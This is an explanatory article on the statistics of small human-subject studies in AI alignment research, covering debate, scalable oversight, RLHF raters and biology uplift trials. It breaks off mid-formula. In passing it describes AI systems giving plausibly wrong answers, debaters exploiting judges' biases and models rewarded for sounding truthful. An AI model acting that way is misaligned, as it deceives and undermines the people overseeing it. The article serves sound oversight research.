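# Small human-subject studies in AI alignment research: what they can show and how they mislead

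## What do alignment researchers use human subjects for, and how many do they use?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Most of its experiments run on computers, but some of its central questions are about people: whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one, whether a method of checking an AI system works when ordinary people use it, and how well people do on the tasks that researchers set for machines. To answer these questions, researchers recruit participants, meaning anyone whose behaviour or judgment they use as data. Many of these studies have between five and fifty participants, but their results can still influence how companies train, test and release AI models.

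*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why alignment researchers should run experiments on people. It starts from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. Developers would instead ask people a very large number of questions about which action or outcome is better, and train a model to reproduce the answers. The plan therefore depends heavily on the people answering, who lack expertise on most subjects, have biases, cannot follow very long reasoning and may answer differently if a question is rephrased. Their task gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because such systems may give answers "that sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". How often people would believe those answers depends on human psychology, so researchers cannot find out by improving the learning algorithm.

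Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. A judge is a participant who decides which answer is correct after reading arguments or advice. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the opponent can expose the lie, but whether this works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would correct a judge's biases if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and that the AI systems would learn to exploit those biases if it was below. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

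AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell's essay that year proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. In one prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal a single pixel of it. The honest debater usually won in informal games. Irving and Askell gave this result little weight because a judge could also catch the liar by asking both debaters to quickly list details of the picture for fifteen seconds, which is hard for a lying human but perhaps not for a lying machine.

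Part of that reasoning is out of date, because language models can now argue at length. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also tried weaker language models as judges, but these did not respond to debates the way people did, so anyone who wants to learn about human oversight still needs human judges.

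### Three roles

Human subjects provide training signals for models. A rater (a participant who scores or compares model outputs) sees two answers to the same question, say about the side effects of a drug, and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the predictor scores highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. Developers also use this kind of judgment to assess finished models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google asking specialists whether its Gemini models had accurately answered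 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Other studies use people as test subjects to evaluate a way of overseeing AI or the help that AI gives. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot directly check the answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) created a small version of that situation in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave participants exam questions that most of them could not answer reliably and a chatbot that often made mistakes, and asked them to work out answers they had good reason to trust. The researchers had the answer key, so they could see when the chatbot had misled someone.

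An uplift trial more directly compares what people achieve with and without access to an AI system. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied people who had never worked in a biology laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied people with minimal laboratory experience in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The laboratory trials matter for safety because several AI companies have tied their commitments to this comparison. Anthropic has pledged to identify whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a list of dangerous things a model can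 output does not show whether it gives such help, since a determined person might have managed with a search engine.

Finally, researchers use human subjects to establish a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on a task. For example, showing that a model performs better than doctors on a medical exam requires giving doctors the exam. Which people belong in the baseline depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, treats experts as often the most informative comparison and requires developers to state how many people they tested and their qualifications.

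One study can use people in more than one of these ways. The participants in the chatbot experiment also answered questions alone, and their scores served as a baseline. One of the two question sets was MMLU, a common test of language models. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody had given its questions to people before.

### How many people

The six studies below cover both oversight and uplift. The largest has about fifty times as many participants as the smallest.

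| Study | Participants | Work involved | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 10 (8 analysed) | 100 multiple-choice questions in each condition | Do people answer hard questions better with an unreliable chatbot to consult? |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 19 | 413 debates and one-sided consultations in total | Does a judge find the truth more often with two opposed experts than with one? |
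| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | 246 programming tasks in total, about two hours each | Do AI tools change how fast experienced developers work on their own projects? |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | A three-day procedure, with up to two attempts | Does a chatbot help novices to make bacteria produce a chosen protein? |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions each | Do chatbots help novices with laboratory tasks that model making a virus? |
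| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 507 | One session each | Does debate move judges towards the truth despite their prior beliefs? |

Other uplift trials mostly fall towards the lower end of this range. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials with 8, 10, 30 and 57 people. Ten people can do a large share of the tasks in such a study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks.

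A study's total number of participants also overstates how many people are in each comparison. The ten laboratory novices in the 2025 study formed two groups of five. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, a trial with 30 participants had three groups of ten, and one with 100 had four groups of 25. Carro's 507 judges took part in five separate experiments, an average of about a hundred in each. Four of the nine public evaluations in the Vaccaro review come with no sample size, so readers can't work out how large their groups were.

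### Why the samples are small

Expert time is expensive. Becker and colleagues paid their developers $150 an hour. At two hours each, 246 tasks come to roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000 (calculated from the published figures, excluding recruitment and analysis). Ten times as many developers, each doing the same amount of work, would have cost about $740,000. Some participants cost less, and the company that supplied Bowman's paid a minimum of $20 an hour. But people with rare skills may decline a lower rate. METR, the research group behind the developer trial, cut the pay to $50 an hour for a follow-up with 57 developers, and METR (2026) believes the cut changed which developers were willing to take part.

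Long tasks also limit the number of participants. Researchers want people to do something close to the real work, which takes time. Hong's 153 novices each attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours in a laboratory. Carro's team could use 507 judges partly because each had so little to do. A language model wrote the debates, which were at most about 600 words long. Human debaters require more preparation. Irving and Askell noted that experimenters must train people to debate well, including when they lie, before the judges' performance means much, and that a change of task may mean starting again with new debaters. Michael's team needed skilled arguers and found most of them nearby. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team and six to the research team.

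Small studies reflect a defensible choice as well as limited budgets. Bowman and colleagues used only 100 questions to put quality of work ahead of quantity, and Becker and colleagues criticise larger experiments on artificial programming tasks for giving up realism to gain scale. A small study may well be more useful than a large one if its task is better suited to the question, but a realistic task does not make the results less subject to chance.

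Research on people also needs permission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's review board for human-subjects research had to approve the 2025 novice study before anyone could enrol. Hong's team got approval from an institutional review board (a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants properly), put every participant through biosafety training, and had outside specialists assess the risks of publishing. These steps don't rule out a large sample, but they add time and make it harder to run a quick second round if the first is inconclusive.

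These studies are more time-sensitive than most research on people because the AI system under study goes out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that frontier models advance "week to week", while a large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse. Hong's trial began on 26 June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the last session, and the researchers gave it to the participants who had AI access, so the treatment changed during the experiment. Their paper appeared the following February. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run such trials for every new model. Recruiting more people usually takes longer, so a researcher can often choose between a small study of a current model and a larger study of one that people have stopped using.

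Irving and Askell could not rule out that the training needed to align a very capable system would take "thousands to tens of thousands of people" and millions of short interactions. Experiments to test whether such people's judgments can be trusted have so far used far fewer people.

### The statistics needed to read these studies

A coin toss is enough to introduce the terms. It is also a reasonable model of a judge guessing between two answers.

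Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 65 heads. A fair coin gives heads half the time, so the effect size, or the size of the difference being studied, is 15 percentage points. Another 100 flips would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. For a proportion, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of flips. Here that is √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 4.8 percentage points.

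A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a proportion like this one, it extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 56% to 74%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, if the coin were fair. For 65 heads in 100 flips, it is about 0.0035. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

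Now suppose there were only 20 flips, with 13 heads. The share of heads is still 65% and the effect size is still 15 points. But the standard error has grown to 10.7 points, the interval runs from about 44% to 86%, and the p-value is 0.26. The result is no longer significant, although the coin may be just as biased as before. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

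A p-value is calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so it can't be the probability that the coin is fair, though people often read it that way. A significant effect can also be small. Getting 51% heads in 10,000 flips is significant, but hardly anyone would care about such a coin. The confidence interval is usually more informative. METR reports that tasks in its first developer trial took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, which includes both a trivial delay and a severe one.

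Researchers can also make the opposite error of treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people rate AI models against each other, finds that in many comparisons, reliably detecting an improvement would take far more judgments than researchers typically collect. When such a comparison is inconclusive, the study often had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference), so the result is poor evidence that the two models are equally good.

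## What can a result from twenty people show?

Suppose a method for helping people judge an AI system's answers raises the share they judge correctly from 74% to 84%. A research team tests it by recruiting 40 people, giving the method to 20 of them, and asking each person one question.

A gain of ten percentage points would be worth having, since it would remove more than a third of the errors. In a group of 20, though, ten points is two people. On average, 14.8 people in the first group would answer correctly and 16.8 in the second, but chance can easily move either number by two.

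The standard error of the difference between two groups combines the uncertainty in each:

√(0.74 × 0.26/20 + 0.84 × 0.16/20) ≈ 0.128

The standard error is about 13 percentage points. The usual test treats a difference as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 25 points. To get a significant result, the team would therefore have to observe a gain two and a half times as large as the real gain of about 10 points.

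If many teams ran this experiment, their estimates would form a bell curve centred on 10 points with a standard deviation of about 13. Only about 12% of the teams would find a significant effect, even though the method works. This percentage is the study's statistical power for a true gain of 10 points.

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. For a ten-point gain, the standard error must fall to about 3.6 points, which takes about 256 people in each group. The table gives the same calculation for some sample sizes in between. Its last two columns describe only the results that reach significance.

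| People per group | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average overstatement | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 25 points | 3.1 times | 2.5% |
| 50 | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 times | 0.3% |
| 100 | 42% | 11 points | 1.5 times | 0.03% |
| 256 | 80% | 7 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

These figures make the small study look slightly better than it is, because they rely on a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for groups of 20. If 12 people answer correctly in one group and 18 in the other, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.02, while Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, gives 0.065. Asking each person more questions would help, but less than getting the same number of extra answers from new people, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

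Power of 12% is common for small effects. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, analysed 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Median power was 12% for effects conventionally called small, 44% for medium ones and 73% for large ones.

A study with twenty people per group can detect a large effect. If a method raised accuracy on a two-choice question from 50%, the level of guessing, to 88%, the study would have about an 80% chance of producing a significant result. When accuracy starts high, there is less room for improvement. If it started at 74%, even a method that raised it to 100% would produce a significant result only about three times in four.

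### Wrong size, wrong direction

Gelman and Carlin (2014) argue in *Beyond Power Calculations* that much of the trouble with low power lies in the significant results, although low power is usually described as a risk of missing a real effect. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design, keeping only the significant results, and comparing those with the true effect.

They define a sign error (Type S) as a significant estimate that points in the wrong direction, and a magnitude error (Type M) as an estimate of the wrong size. They measure magnitude error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

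If D is the true effect, s is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then the chance of a significant result is 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) in the right direction and Φ(−1.96 − D/s) in the wrong direction. Power is the sum of these two chances, and the sign error rate is the second divided by the power. In the example, D/s is 0.78, so the chances are about 11.9% and 0.3%, and about one significant result in forty would make a helpful method look harmful.

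Exaggeration is the much larger problem. A significant result in the right direction must be at least 25 points, so it overstates the gain at least 2.5 times. These results average about 31 points, which gives the exaggeration ratio of 3.1. The experiment itself is not biased, because the average estimate across all the teams, significant or not, would be the true gain of 10 points. The error comes from looking only at the significant results, which are all that readers can see if the other teams never publish.

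Sign errors and exaggeration both get worse as the true effect shrinks. If the method raised accuracy by two points, from 74% to 76%, about a third of the statistically significant results from groups of 20 would point the wrong way, and the significant results would exaggerate the effect by a factor of about 16 on average. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below 50%, and sign errors become serious when it falls below 10%.

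One of Gelman and Carlin's cases is a published study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. The standard error was about 8 points. Polls showed support for President Obama moving by only 7 points during the 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took two points as a generous guess at the real difference. On that guess, the study had 6% power, a 24% chance that a significant result had the wrong sign, and an exaggeration ratio of 9.7. The sample size a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Another of their cases, a study of whether attractive parents have more daughters, had 2,972 respondents and was still too small, because any real difference is probably well under one percentage point.

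This is why "it was significant even with a small sample" should not reassure anyone. Noise produces large estimates as well as hiding effects, and when the sample is small, only large estimates count as significant. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* discusses the mistaken belief that an effect must be strong to show up through so much noise. It uses Loken and Gelman's name for this, the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

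That reasoning would be sound if very large effects were plausible to begin with, as they sometimes are. In the example they are impossible, because accuracy starts at 74% and cannot rise by more than 26 points. If a team reports 60% without the method and 90% with it, then probably, by chance, the comparison group did worse than usual and the treated group did better than usual.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that these calculations help with neither designing nor interpreting an individual study. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens also argues that the sign error rate merely repackages error rates that statisticians already use. The calculations also depend on a guess about the size of the true effect, so a sceptic can always guess low enough to make a study look worthless.

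Lakens and his colleagues would rather report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. In the example it is 25 points, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about how well the method works. In a reply below Lakens's post, Gelman concedes that he rarely uses the error calculations in his own applied work, because he rarely selects results by significance, but he recommends them to people who do. Neither side disputes the exaggeration itself. A reader who knows that nothing under 25 points could have been significant already has good reason to distrust a reported gain of 30. But neither the critical effect size nor the exaggeration ratio can be used to correct an estimate. A ratio of 3.1 is an average over many studies, so dividing one team's estimate by it does not recover the true effect.

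### How many significant findings are true?

We have so far assumed that the method works. But researchers also test methods that do nothing, and some of those tests come out significant by chance. How often a significant finding is true therefore depends on the share of tested methods that work. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous.

Let R be the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, meaning the number of true hypotheses for each false one. Let α be the significance threshold, normally 0.05, which is also the chance that a test of a useless method comes out significant. Suppose researchers test 1,000 methods and R is 0.25, so 200 work and 800 do not. At 12% power, 24 of the working methods give significant results, and so do 40 of the useless ones (5%). Only 24 of the 64 significant findings, or about 38%, are true. At 80% power,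 there would be 160 true findings and the same 40 false ones, so 80% would be true.

In general, for every false hypothesis there are R true ones. The true ones yield power × R significant findings and the false one yields α, so

share of significant findings that are true = power × R / (power × R + α).

A significant finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. When R is 0.25, that requires power above 20%, which the study with 20 people per group does not have.

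Ioannidis then added bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting that turns a result that should have been negative into a reported finding. If bias changes 10% of the results that would otherwise have been negative, the share of findings that are true in the example falls from 38% to about 26% at low power, and from 80% to about 59% at high power.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suppose but denied that Ioannidis had proved most claims false. They found his argument partly circular, because the only kinds of study that came out more likely true than false were those to which he had given at least even odds at the start. They also objected that the model treats a p-value of 0.001 as no stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and that even the bias he called "minimal" removes much of a study's evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied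 that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. The objection about p-values is correct but does little to help small studies, because with 20 people per group, a p-value of 0.001 would take a difference of about 42 points.

A more basic complaint is that most methods probably help or hurt a little, so sorting effects into "true" and "false" is artificial. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, rebuilt the model with effects drawn from several continuous distributions and counted an effect as true if it was larger than half a standard deviation. For a competently run trial with 20% power, pre-study odds of one to five and some bias, Ioannidis's formula gives 23% true findings, and the continuous versions gave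 between 22% and 25%. The results differed more for well-powered studies, where the share of true findings fell because large samples also detect effects too small to matter. The simulation kept one of the original model's harshest assumptions, that negative results are never published.

The share of true findings also depends on R, which nobody knows, so a single percentage for a whole field is mostly a guess about R. Ioannidis gives the example of searching 100,000 genetic variants for the ten or so that affect a disease, where the odds for each variant are tiny. A team testing an oversight method may have much better odds if it has good theoretical reasons to expect the method to work. If half of such methods work, R is 1, and the share of true findings is 71% at 12% power and 94% at 80% power. If one in eleven works, R is 0.1, and the shares fall to 19% and 62%.

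The comparison between studies still holds. After a significant result, the odds that the hypothesis is true are R × power/α, where R is the starting odds. A significant result therefore multiplies the starting odds by about 2.4 at 12% power and by 16 at 80% power. Those multipliers don't depend on R, so an optimist and a pessimist about a method should both be moved much less by the small study.

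One possible response is to tighten the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments on people using AI, sets α at 0.005 for novel causal claims. In the example, with R at 0.25, this raises the share of significant findings that are true from 38% to about half. But power drops to about 2%, and a gain must reach 36 points to be significant, so every significant gain is at least 3.6 times the true gain. The stricter threshold therefore makes the surviving estimates worse unless the sample also grows.

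### Power calculated after the fact

All the power figures above assume a true effect chosen for the example. Real researchers don't know the true effect, and may be tempted to use the one they have just observed. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment. Two of those journals asked authors for one as a matter of policy.

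Their objection to calculating power from the observed effect is that it adds no new information, because for a given test the p-value fully determines the observed power. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is right at the significance threshold. If the true effect equalled the observed one, about half of all repetitions would be significant, so observed power is about 50%. Observed power rises as the p-value falls.

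The team that saw 60% against 90% would calculate an observed power of about 65% and might conclude that its sample had been nearly adequate. The real power was 12%. The calculation gave a higher figure because it used the team's exaggerated estimate of the effect.

Observed power is misleading in a different way when a result is not significant. It will almost always be low, so the team can always say that the study was too small to find the effect. It also can't support a claim that there is no effect, because among non-significant experiments, higher observed power means a lower p-value and so stronger evidence for an effect. Hoenig and Heisey recommend looking at the confidence interval instead. A team that observed a gain of exactly 10 points would have an interval from about −15 to 35, so the study would have ruled out very little.

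Calculating power before an experiment deserves more trust than calculating it afterward only if the assumed effect comes from a better source. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticizes researchers for treating planning calculations as good practice and later ones as suspect, even when both depend on the same sort of estimate.

A small pilot study can lead a team to make its next study too small as well. Suppose the team treats its 60% against 90% as a pilot and plans a proper experiment with 80% power to detect a 30-point gain. The standard formula gives 29 people per group. Since the true gain is 10 points, the new study has only about 16% power and will most likely fail to detect it. The team may then conclude that the method doesn't work, when both studies were too small to tell.

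*The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes the same mistake in replications, where researchers take a published effect at face value and choose a sample that would give them, say, a 90% chance of finding it again. Significant published effects tend to be overestimates, so the real chance is lower. Selection also affects unpublished pilots. Researchers tend to go on to a larger study only when the pilot looks promising, which causes what *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* (Albers and Lakens, 2018) calls "follow-up bias".

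A pilot can still provide other numbers needed for planning, such as how often people answer correctly without help, but 20 people are too few to estimate even that well. The standard error on the 74% is about 10 points. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilots for medical trials, suggests 60 to 100 people per group to estimate such a rate.

*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* treats the effect size to plan for as mainly a judgement about what the main trial needs to detect. If ten points is the smallest gain that would justify using the method, the team needs about 256 people per group whatever the pilot found, or about 1,100 per group if five points would be enough. Gelman and Carlin are wary of this approach too, because the smallest effect that would matter can easily be larger than the effect that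 exists. In that case, a study can look well powered and still exaggerate the effect. The smallest useful gain is a sensible basis for deciding how many people to recruit, but judging a significant estimate afterwards requires knowing what gain was plausible on outside evidence before anyone saw the data.

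## Why do many judgments from a few people not make a large sample?

The easiest way to enlarge a study is to ask each person more questions. Ten judges who answer 40 questions each produce 400 judgments, with far less recruiting than 400 judges would take. But the standard errors calculated so far assume that observations are independent, meaning that one answer doesn't help predict the next, and answers from the same judge usually do help predict each other. A statistical test's unit of analysis is what it counts as one independent observation, so this study's sample size is 400 if the unit is a judgment and ten if it is a person.

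Suppose half of all potential judges are careful and get 90% of questions right, while the other half are careless and get 60% right. Average accuracy is 75%. A team that recruits ten judges could easily end up with seven careful ones, who would bring the group's average to about 81%, or only three, who would bring it to about 69%. Asking those ten judges more questions would measure their accuracy more precisely, but in either case their average would still be about six points away from the average for all potential judges.

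### The design effect

The correlation between two judgments by the same person, ρ, equals the share of the total variance in judgments that comes from differences between people. In the example, judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the variance between people is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 75% accuracy is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so ρ is 0.0225 / 0.1875 = 0.12.

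If a single judgment has variance v, the average of m independent judgments has variance v/m. When one person makes all m judgments, each one also shares some of its error with the other m − 1, and the variance of the average becomes

(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second factor, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because judgments are clustered within people. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. If 10 judges make 40 judgments each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 400 judgments carry about as much information as 82 independent ones.

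| Judges | Judgments each | Total judgments | Equivalent independent judgments (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 82 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

The last column never rises above 100, however many judgments the ten judges make, because the equivalent number approaches the number of judges divided by ρ (here 10/0.1) as m grows. Ten thousand judgments from ten people therefore carry slightly less information than one judgment each from a hundred people.

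Treating judgments from the same person as independent makes a study look much more precise than it is. At 75% accuracy, 400 independent judgments would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but 400 judgments from ten judges give 4.8. Suppose a team tests two equally good methods, each with a separate group of ten judges, and treats the 400 judgments from each group as independent. A test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time, but with a design effect of 4.9 it would give one about 38% of the time.

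In practice, ρ can be larger than 0.1. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses scores that human raters gave to recordings of an AI agent. Differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variance in the scores, and adding the rater's identity raised this to 16.2%. That suggests a ρ of very roughly 0.15. At that value, ten raters could never supply the equivalent of more than about 67 independent judgments, however many scores they gave (calculated from the published figures). Raters differed in how harshly they judged matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly differed when recording whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing.

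Readers can apply the formula only if they know ρ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers with clustered data to report ρ, which it calls the intraclass correlation.

### Differences in skill and differences in effect

Cross-subject variance includes differences in people's skill and differences in how much a method helps them. Only the second is a problem in a study that tests each person both with and without the method.

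The team subtracts each judge's score without the method from their score with it, which cancels out differences in skill. If a careful judge goes from 90% to 95% and a careless one from 60% to 65%, both have gained five points, and the 30-point gap between them disappears from the result. The design effect of 4.9 applies to the judges' average accuracy and to comparisons between separate groups of people, but not to this comparison.

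Differences in the effect do not cancel. If the method adds 20 points for some judges and nothing for others, the average gain among ten judges depends on which ten the team happened to recruit. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain across people, and σ² the variance of a single judgment around that person's own average. With J people who each make m judgments in each condition, the variance of the average gain is

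τ²/J + 2σ²/(Jm).

The first term reflects chance in who took part. The second reflects chance in individual answers, and it includes a 2 because each person's gain is a difference between two averages. Collecting more judgments per person shrinks only the second term, while recruiting more people shrinks both.

If τ is 10 percentage points and σ² is 0.2 (about right for someone who answers 72% of questions correctly), ten people with 200 judgments per condition give a variance of 0.001 + 0.0002, or a standard error of about 3.5 points. Forty people with 50 judgments per condition give a variance of 0.00025 + 0.0002, or a standard error of about 2.1 points. Both studies collect 4,000 judgments in total. The ten-person study couldn't match the forty-person study even with unlimited judgments, because its standard error can't fall below 10/√10, or about 3.2 points.

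*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a paper on research traditions in psychology, examines whether adding people or adding trials increases statistical power more. Social psychologists usually test many people a few times each, while researchers in psychophysics, who study how sensation depends on physical stimuli, test a few people many times. The paper finds that adding people gives the most power. Additional trials can still help. With the numbers above, the two sources of variance are equal at 40 judgments per condition, so a researcher who has collected only five per condition from each participant can still gain a lot by collecting more.

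A small study with repeated testing can still be a sensible design. Its standard error of 3.5 points is about the same as in the earlier example, which had 256 people in each group and asked each person one question. The small study needs far fewer people in large part because it tests the same people in both conditions, which keeps differences in their overall skill out of the comparison. If the team instead put ten people in each of two separate groups, with 200 judgments per person, those differences would affect the result. With the 15-point spread in skill from the first example, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, despite twice as many participants and the same number of judgments.

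### Random intercepts and random slopes

Researchers usually handle both kinds of difference with a mixed-effects model. For a judgment by person j, it can be written as

judgment = β₀ + aⱼ + (β₁ + bⱼ)x + e,

where x is 0 without the method and 1 with it. β₀ is the average score without the method, and β₁ is the average gain, which is usually what the study is about. The random intercept aⱼ is how far person j's score without the method lies above or below the average. The random slope bⱼ is how much more or less than average the method helps person j, and its variance is τ². Whatever remains goes into e, with variance σ². For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually apply the same structure to the log odds of a correct answer. "Random" here means that the model treats the participants as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

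*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), a study of people rating research papers, uses intercepts to capture how severe each judge is overall and slopes to capture how much weight each judge gives to particular characteristics of a paper. Because these weights can differ, two equally severe judges can still disagree about which papers are good.

A common mistake is to include a random intercept for each participant but leave out the random slope. *ScholarEval* (2025) compares two AI systems that assess research ideas, using experts who each contributed several ideas. Because ratings from one expert are not independent, it uses a mixed model instead of an ordinary t-test. This is an improvement, but the model as described has only a random intercept for each expert, which accounts for some experts rating consistently higher or lower than others. It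 has no random slope to account for some experts preferring one system much more strongly than others do. If experts differ in this way, the average preference depends on who took part.

In the ten-person study above, leaving out the slope removes the τ²/J term and shrinks the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.4. If the method had no effect on average but helped some people and hurt others, with τ still at 10 points, an analysis without the slope would find a significant effect about 42% of the time. Readers therefore can't tell whether a paper's standard error is right just from its statement that it "used a mixed model". Michael and colleagues treated debates as independent in their main test. When they also fitted a model with both terms for judges, the p-value for debate against one-sided consultation rose from 0.04 to 0.0487.

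### Estimating variance from ten people

So far τ has been known, but a real team has to estimate it from the same few participants. If ten people's measured gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the population runs from about 7 to 18 points. A team that happens to recruit ten people who respond alike will underestimate the variation, calculate a standard error that is too small, and may wrongly declare a result significant.

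The standard correction is to require a larger effect before calling it significant. The simplest version runs a t-test on each person's average gain. The mean of those averages must then be at least 2.26 standard errors from zero with ten people, or 2.78 with five, instead of the 1.96 that applies to large samples. Using 1.96 anyway would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 8% with ten people and 12% with five. The correction also reduces power. In the ten-person study, the chance of detecting a true ten-point gain drops from about 82% to about 73%.

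Mixed models need the same kind of adjustment, and some software applies it only if the user selects it. With few people, a model may also estimate the variance of the slopes as exactly zero when it is not, which has the same effect as leaving that variance out of the model.

Resampling methods don't avoid the problem. The bootstrap builds a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data already collected, so it cannot show variation that the original sample missed. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulated AI evaluations to warn against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. Arawjo also built a software package that reports no statistics for samples under 15. Those samples consist of test items, not people, so the exact limits may not carry over. If they did, ten judges would be too few for the package to analyse, however many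 judgments they had made.

### Questions and stimuli are samples too

The same reasoning applies to the questions. Suppose researchers want to know whether people spot an AI system's mistakes more easily in chemistry than in law, and they write 20 questions on each subject. With thousands of participants, they could show that these 20 chemistry questions are easier than these 20 law questions. But the chemistry questions they wrote may happen to be easy, and recruiting more people wouldn't rule that out.

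The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Language researchers tested samples of people on samples of words and drew conclusions about words in general, but their statistics allowed only for the sampling of people. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, an overview of his research, Clark calls the resulting claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

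His remedy was a test statistic, F′, that accounts for variation among both people and words, and an approximation, min F′, that is easier to calculate. Forster and Dickinson tested both on simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Tests that accounted for variation among only people or only words could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as they should. But Clark's statistics were very conservative, and so more likely to miss real effects, when words differed little or when people responded to the treatment in similar ways. Mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation from the data, have since become the usual approach.

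Good design can remove part of the problem. If half the participants answer a question with the method and the other half answer it without, the question's difficulty cancels, just as skill cancels when each person is in both conditions. What remains is that the method may help more with some questions than with others. Each person now answers K questions, half of them in each condition, and the variance of the average gain becomes

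τ²/J + ω²/K + 4σ²/(JK),

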